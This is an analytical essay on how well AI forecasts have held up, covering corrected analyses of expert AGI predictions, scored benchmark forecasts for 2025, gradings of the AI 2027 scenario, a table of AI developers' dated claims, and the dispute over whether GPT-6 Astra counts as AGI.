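The best-known conclusion was that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this to a spreadsheet mistake. The public data do not record who was an expert. One column records how each person reached their date, and 62 of its entries are labelled "expert authority", the same number as the supposed experts. The label seems to cover experts who gave no reasons and other people who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree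 that they made the mistake.

Armstrong then compared four groups using people's actual backgrounds:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups' forecasts no longer look alike. People working on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, as one would expect if optimists are drawn to the subject. The table cannot show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

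The clustering around 20 years remained after the correction in every group except "everyone else". It is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it looks, for the same reason that a date always three years away can be consistent. A community that always put its median 20 years ahead would have given about an 18% chance to fifty years without AI (0.5 to the power of 50/20), so fifty such years count against its forecasts, but not overwhelmingly.

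The comparison with failed predictions is also weak. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 could not be in the failed group, however wrong it was. The data also include a 1970s survey as a single prediction, although most of the computer scientists who answered it apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Researchers who volunteer a date in print may be more optimistic than those who give one only when asked.

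Wide disagreement between forecasts remains. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that when predicted dates differ by a century, many must be wrong, but their overall distribution could still be informative.

### How forecasters did on 2025

Forecasts for the next year can be scored quickly, unlike AGI forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

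Survey respondents predicted the best score any AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The starting scores in the table include results from OpenAI's o3, which came out while the survey was being prepared and changed several of them.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
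| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. Forecasters did worse on the effects of AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

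In other questions, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

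In the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 developments about as accurately as those who expected it later. Those expecting it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accurate forecasts for 2025 therefore don't show that a forecaster's AGI date is right. Two people can agree that models will solve 40% of FrontierMath and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how relevant those problems are to AGI.

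The Forecasting Research Institute's panel more consistently underestimated progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In an earlier study, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

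This error is a reason to suspect that the panel's median of 2050 for AGI is too late, but nobody knows how much to correct the date for it. Experts who expected slower progress on a programming test may still have been right that a high score leaves most of a programmer's work undone. The institute plans to identify the panellists who do best on questions like these and look at what they believe about other topics, which would help if enough panellists answer both sets of questions.

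### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it contains numbers for particular dates. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked its predictions for 2025 and estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

They calculated a multiplier for each prediction, where 1 meant that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 meant that it was half as fast. Some of the gaps were large. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

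The overall figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected, so they first grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Treating all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The score depends on whether predictions are averaged individually or by category. Suppose the seven computing predictions are exactly on pace and the other eight, spread over four categories, are at half pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15 = 73%. The average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5 = 60%. Grouping by category seems reasonable, since most disagreement about AGI concerns what computing power will achieve, but the authors chose it after the results were available.

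They also had to choose which forecast to compare actual progress with. They estimated that METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph they published with the scenario, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the forecast of AI's effect on the speed of AI research at 17%, the result that drew the most criticism. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% mainly reflected less relevant measures. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mostly because they had changed their minds about where AI started.

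Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.3 at the start of the year and 1.6 by the end, a gain of 0.3. The authors later decide that the figures were really 1.1 and 1.35. Measured from the scenario's starting point, the gain is only 0.05, or 17% of what they predicted. Measured from the corrected starting point, it is 0.25, or 83%. Both measurements reflect a real error, but a wrong starting point delays the forecast once, while slow growth would delay it more each year.

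In the scenario, the move from automated coding to superintelligence runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. If progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so the same events would run from December 2027 to about May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

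In August 2026, the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging. Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast, which implied that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the change from February came from scoring different predictions. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction that had gone badly, and the computing power predictions for late 2025. It also scored AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much AI progress sped up between February and August.

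Some misses can't be measured as faster or slower progress. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The leading American company in the scenario also protects itself against skilled criminals and insiders, a standard that the group thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had met. The largest numerical error concerned how prominent AI would be in a public survey.

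All these grades come from people whose reputations depend on the scenario. They published their spreadsheet, their alternative averages and their worst results, so critics can recalculate the totals. But several inputs, such as AI's effect on research, are their own estimates, and an independent grader might have chosen different values.

A more serious problem for scoring *AI 2027* is that its early part describes fairly ordinary progress, while its most disputed claims concern what happens once AI automates research. Second Thoughts wrote that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who don't will make similar predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland thinks evidence will appear before then but will need careful interpretation. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is the kind of evidence he had in mind, since someone extrapolating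 a steady trend would not have predicted it.

An outside grader has tried something similar with *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

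### Developers' claims that have come due

The table covers well-known claims by developers that were due by the end of 2026 or soon after. The verdicts are as of early December 2026.

| Claim | Wording | Due | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, New York Times interview, July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Models still failed at many ordinary office tasks | Missed |
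| Musk, post on X, March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | In January 2026, Musk still put this in the future | Missed |
| Altman, blog, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Coding agents spread quickly, general ones did not | Cannot be judged |
| Amodei, Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026 | Missed |
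| Amodei, same event | AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | The same figure | Missed, but weakly worded |
| Altman, blog, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely" bring systems that find "novel insights" | End of 2026 | AI proved new theorems | Met |
| Altman, TIME, August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | End of 2026 | OpenAI had "not quite" reached AGI in August | Not yet due |
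| Musk, Davos, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of the year, or the next at the latest | End of 2026 or 2027 | METR found in November that models did poorly when work needed judgement | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | The same METR finding | Not yet due |

Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code is the most instructive miss, because it has a number and a short deadline but does not say whose code he meant. In October 2025, he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it works with. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after the deadline. The two statements could both be true if, for example, he was also counting code that was never merged. Suppose engineers produce 1,000 lines of code, of which 600 are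 temporary scripts written entirely by AI. If AI also writes 300 of the 400 lines they merge, it has written 90% of all the code but only 75% of the merged code.

The claim was clearly wrong for the software industry as a whole. Google's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was involved in well over 30% of the company's new code, and most companies had adopted AI more slowly than Google. But Amodei was right about the direction. AI had written only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, and a forecast that this share would stay below 20% would have been much further off than his.

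Musk's dates have moved in both directions. In 2020 he expected AI to be far ahead of people by 2025. In May 2022 he wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, but in 2024 he moved the date up to the end of 2025. In January 2026 he gave the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest. Between his 2022 and 2024 forecasts, ChatGPT came out and he founded xAI, in 2023, so the change could reflect new evidence, business interests or both.

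Musk has sometimes given a probability. In October 2025, he put the chance that xAI's Grok 5 model would achieve AGI at 10% "and rising". If the model falls short, his Brier score will be 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0. Almost anyone could get 0.01 by giving each new model a 10% chance of AGI, so a scorer would have to compare him with other people who forecast the same model.

Altman's prediction about agents is hard to score for another reason. Lifland and Kokotajlo observed that general-purpose agents struggled to attract users in 2025, while Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September. Neither fact settles whether agents "materially" changed what companies produced. Outsiders also have difficulty judging OpenAI's announcement that it had built a research intern.

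The table can't provide a fair success rate for each leader, because journalists are more likely to remember bold claims than cautious ones, and bold claims are more likely to be wrong. A fair test would collect, before anyone knew the results, every dated statement a company's leaders made in a given year.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model "saturates" the games of ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve. The same day, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published Astra's scores of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features.

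The dispute over the scores is partly about what the test should measure. A model that forgets what it learned three moves ago will do badly however well it reasons, so the higher score is a better guide to what customers can achieve with Astra. Models from different companies should be compared using the same software, and ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score for that. By that measure, Astra was still far ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in July.

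Even the higher score does not establish that Astra is AGI, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming this. François Chollet, who created the original test, wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A perfect score on one test does not meet that condition, because the next test might expose another weakness. ARC-AGI-3 exposed one in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5% on it, although models had nearly solved the first version of the test.

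The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported on 7 September that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AGI, also disputed that Astra qualified as AGI. In 2022 he had described AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a person's. Under that definition, one kind of serious, repeated failure could disqualify a model.

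OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which neither game score tests directly. That definition is loose enough that Greg Brockman and Marcus could accept the same test results and still disagree. Brockman could sincerely say he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, and Marcus could point to jobs the same model could not do reliably.

Marcus had earlier proposed a way to avoid this kind of argument. When Musk gave 2029 as his date for AGI in 2022, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and listed five tasks, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them by 2029. Musk did not take the bet. The list is arguably a poor definition of AGI, since it gives heavy weight to cooking and films, but people who otherwise disagree could use it to decide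 who had won.

Without an agreement like that, the better forecast can depend on how AGI is defined. A's 60% for the end of 2026 was better if Astra counts as AGI, but B's 10% was better if Astra doesn't count and nothing else qualifies by the end of December.
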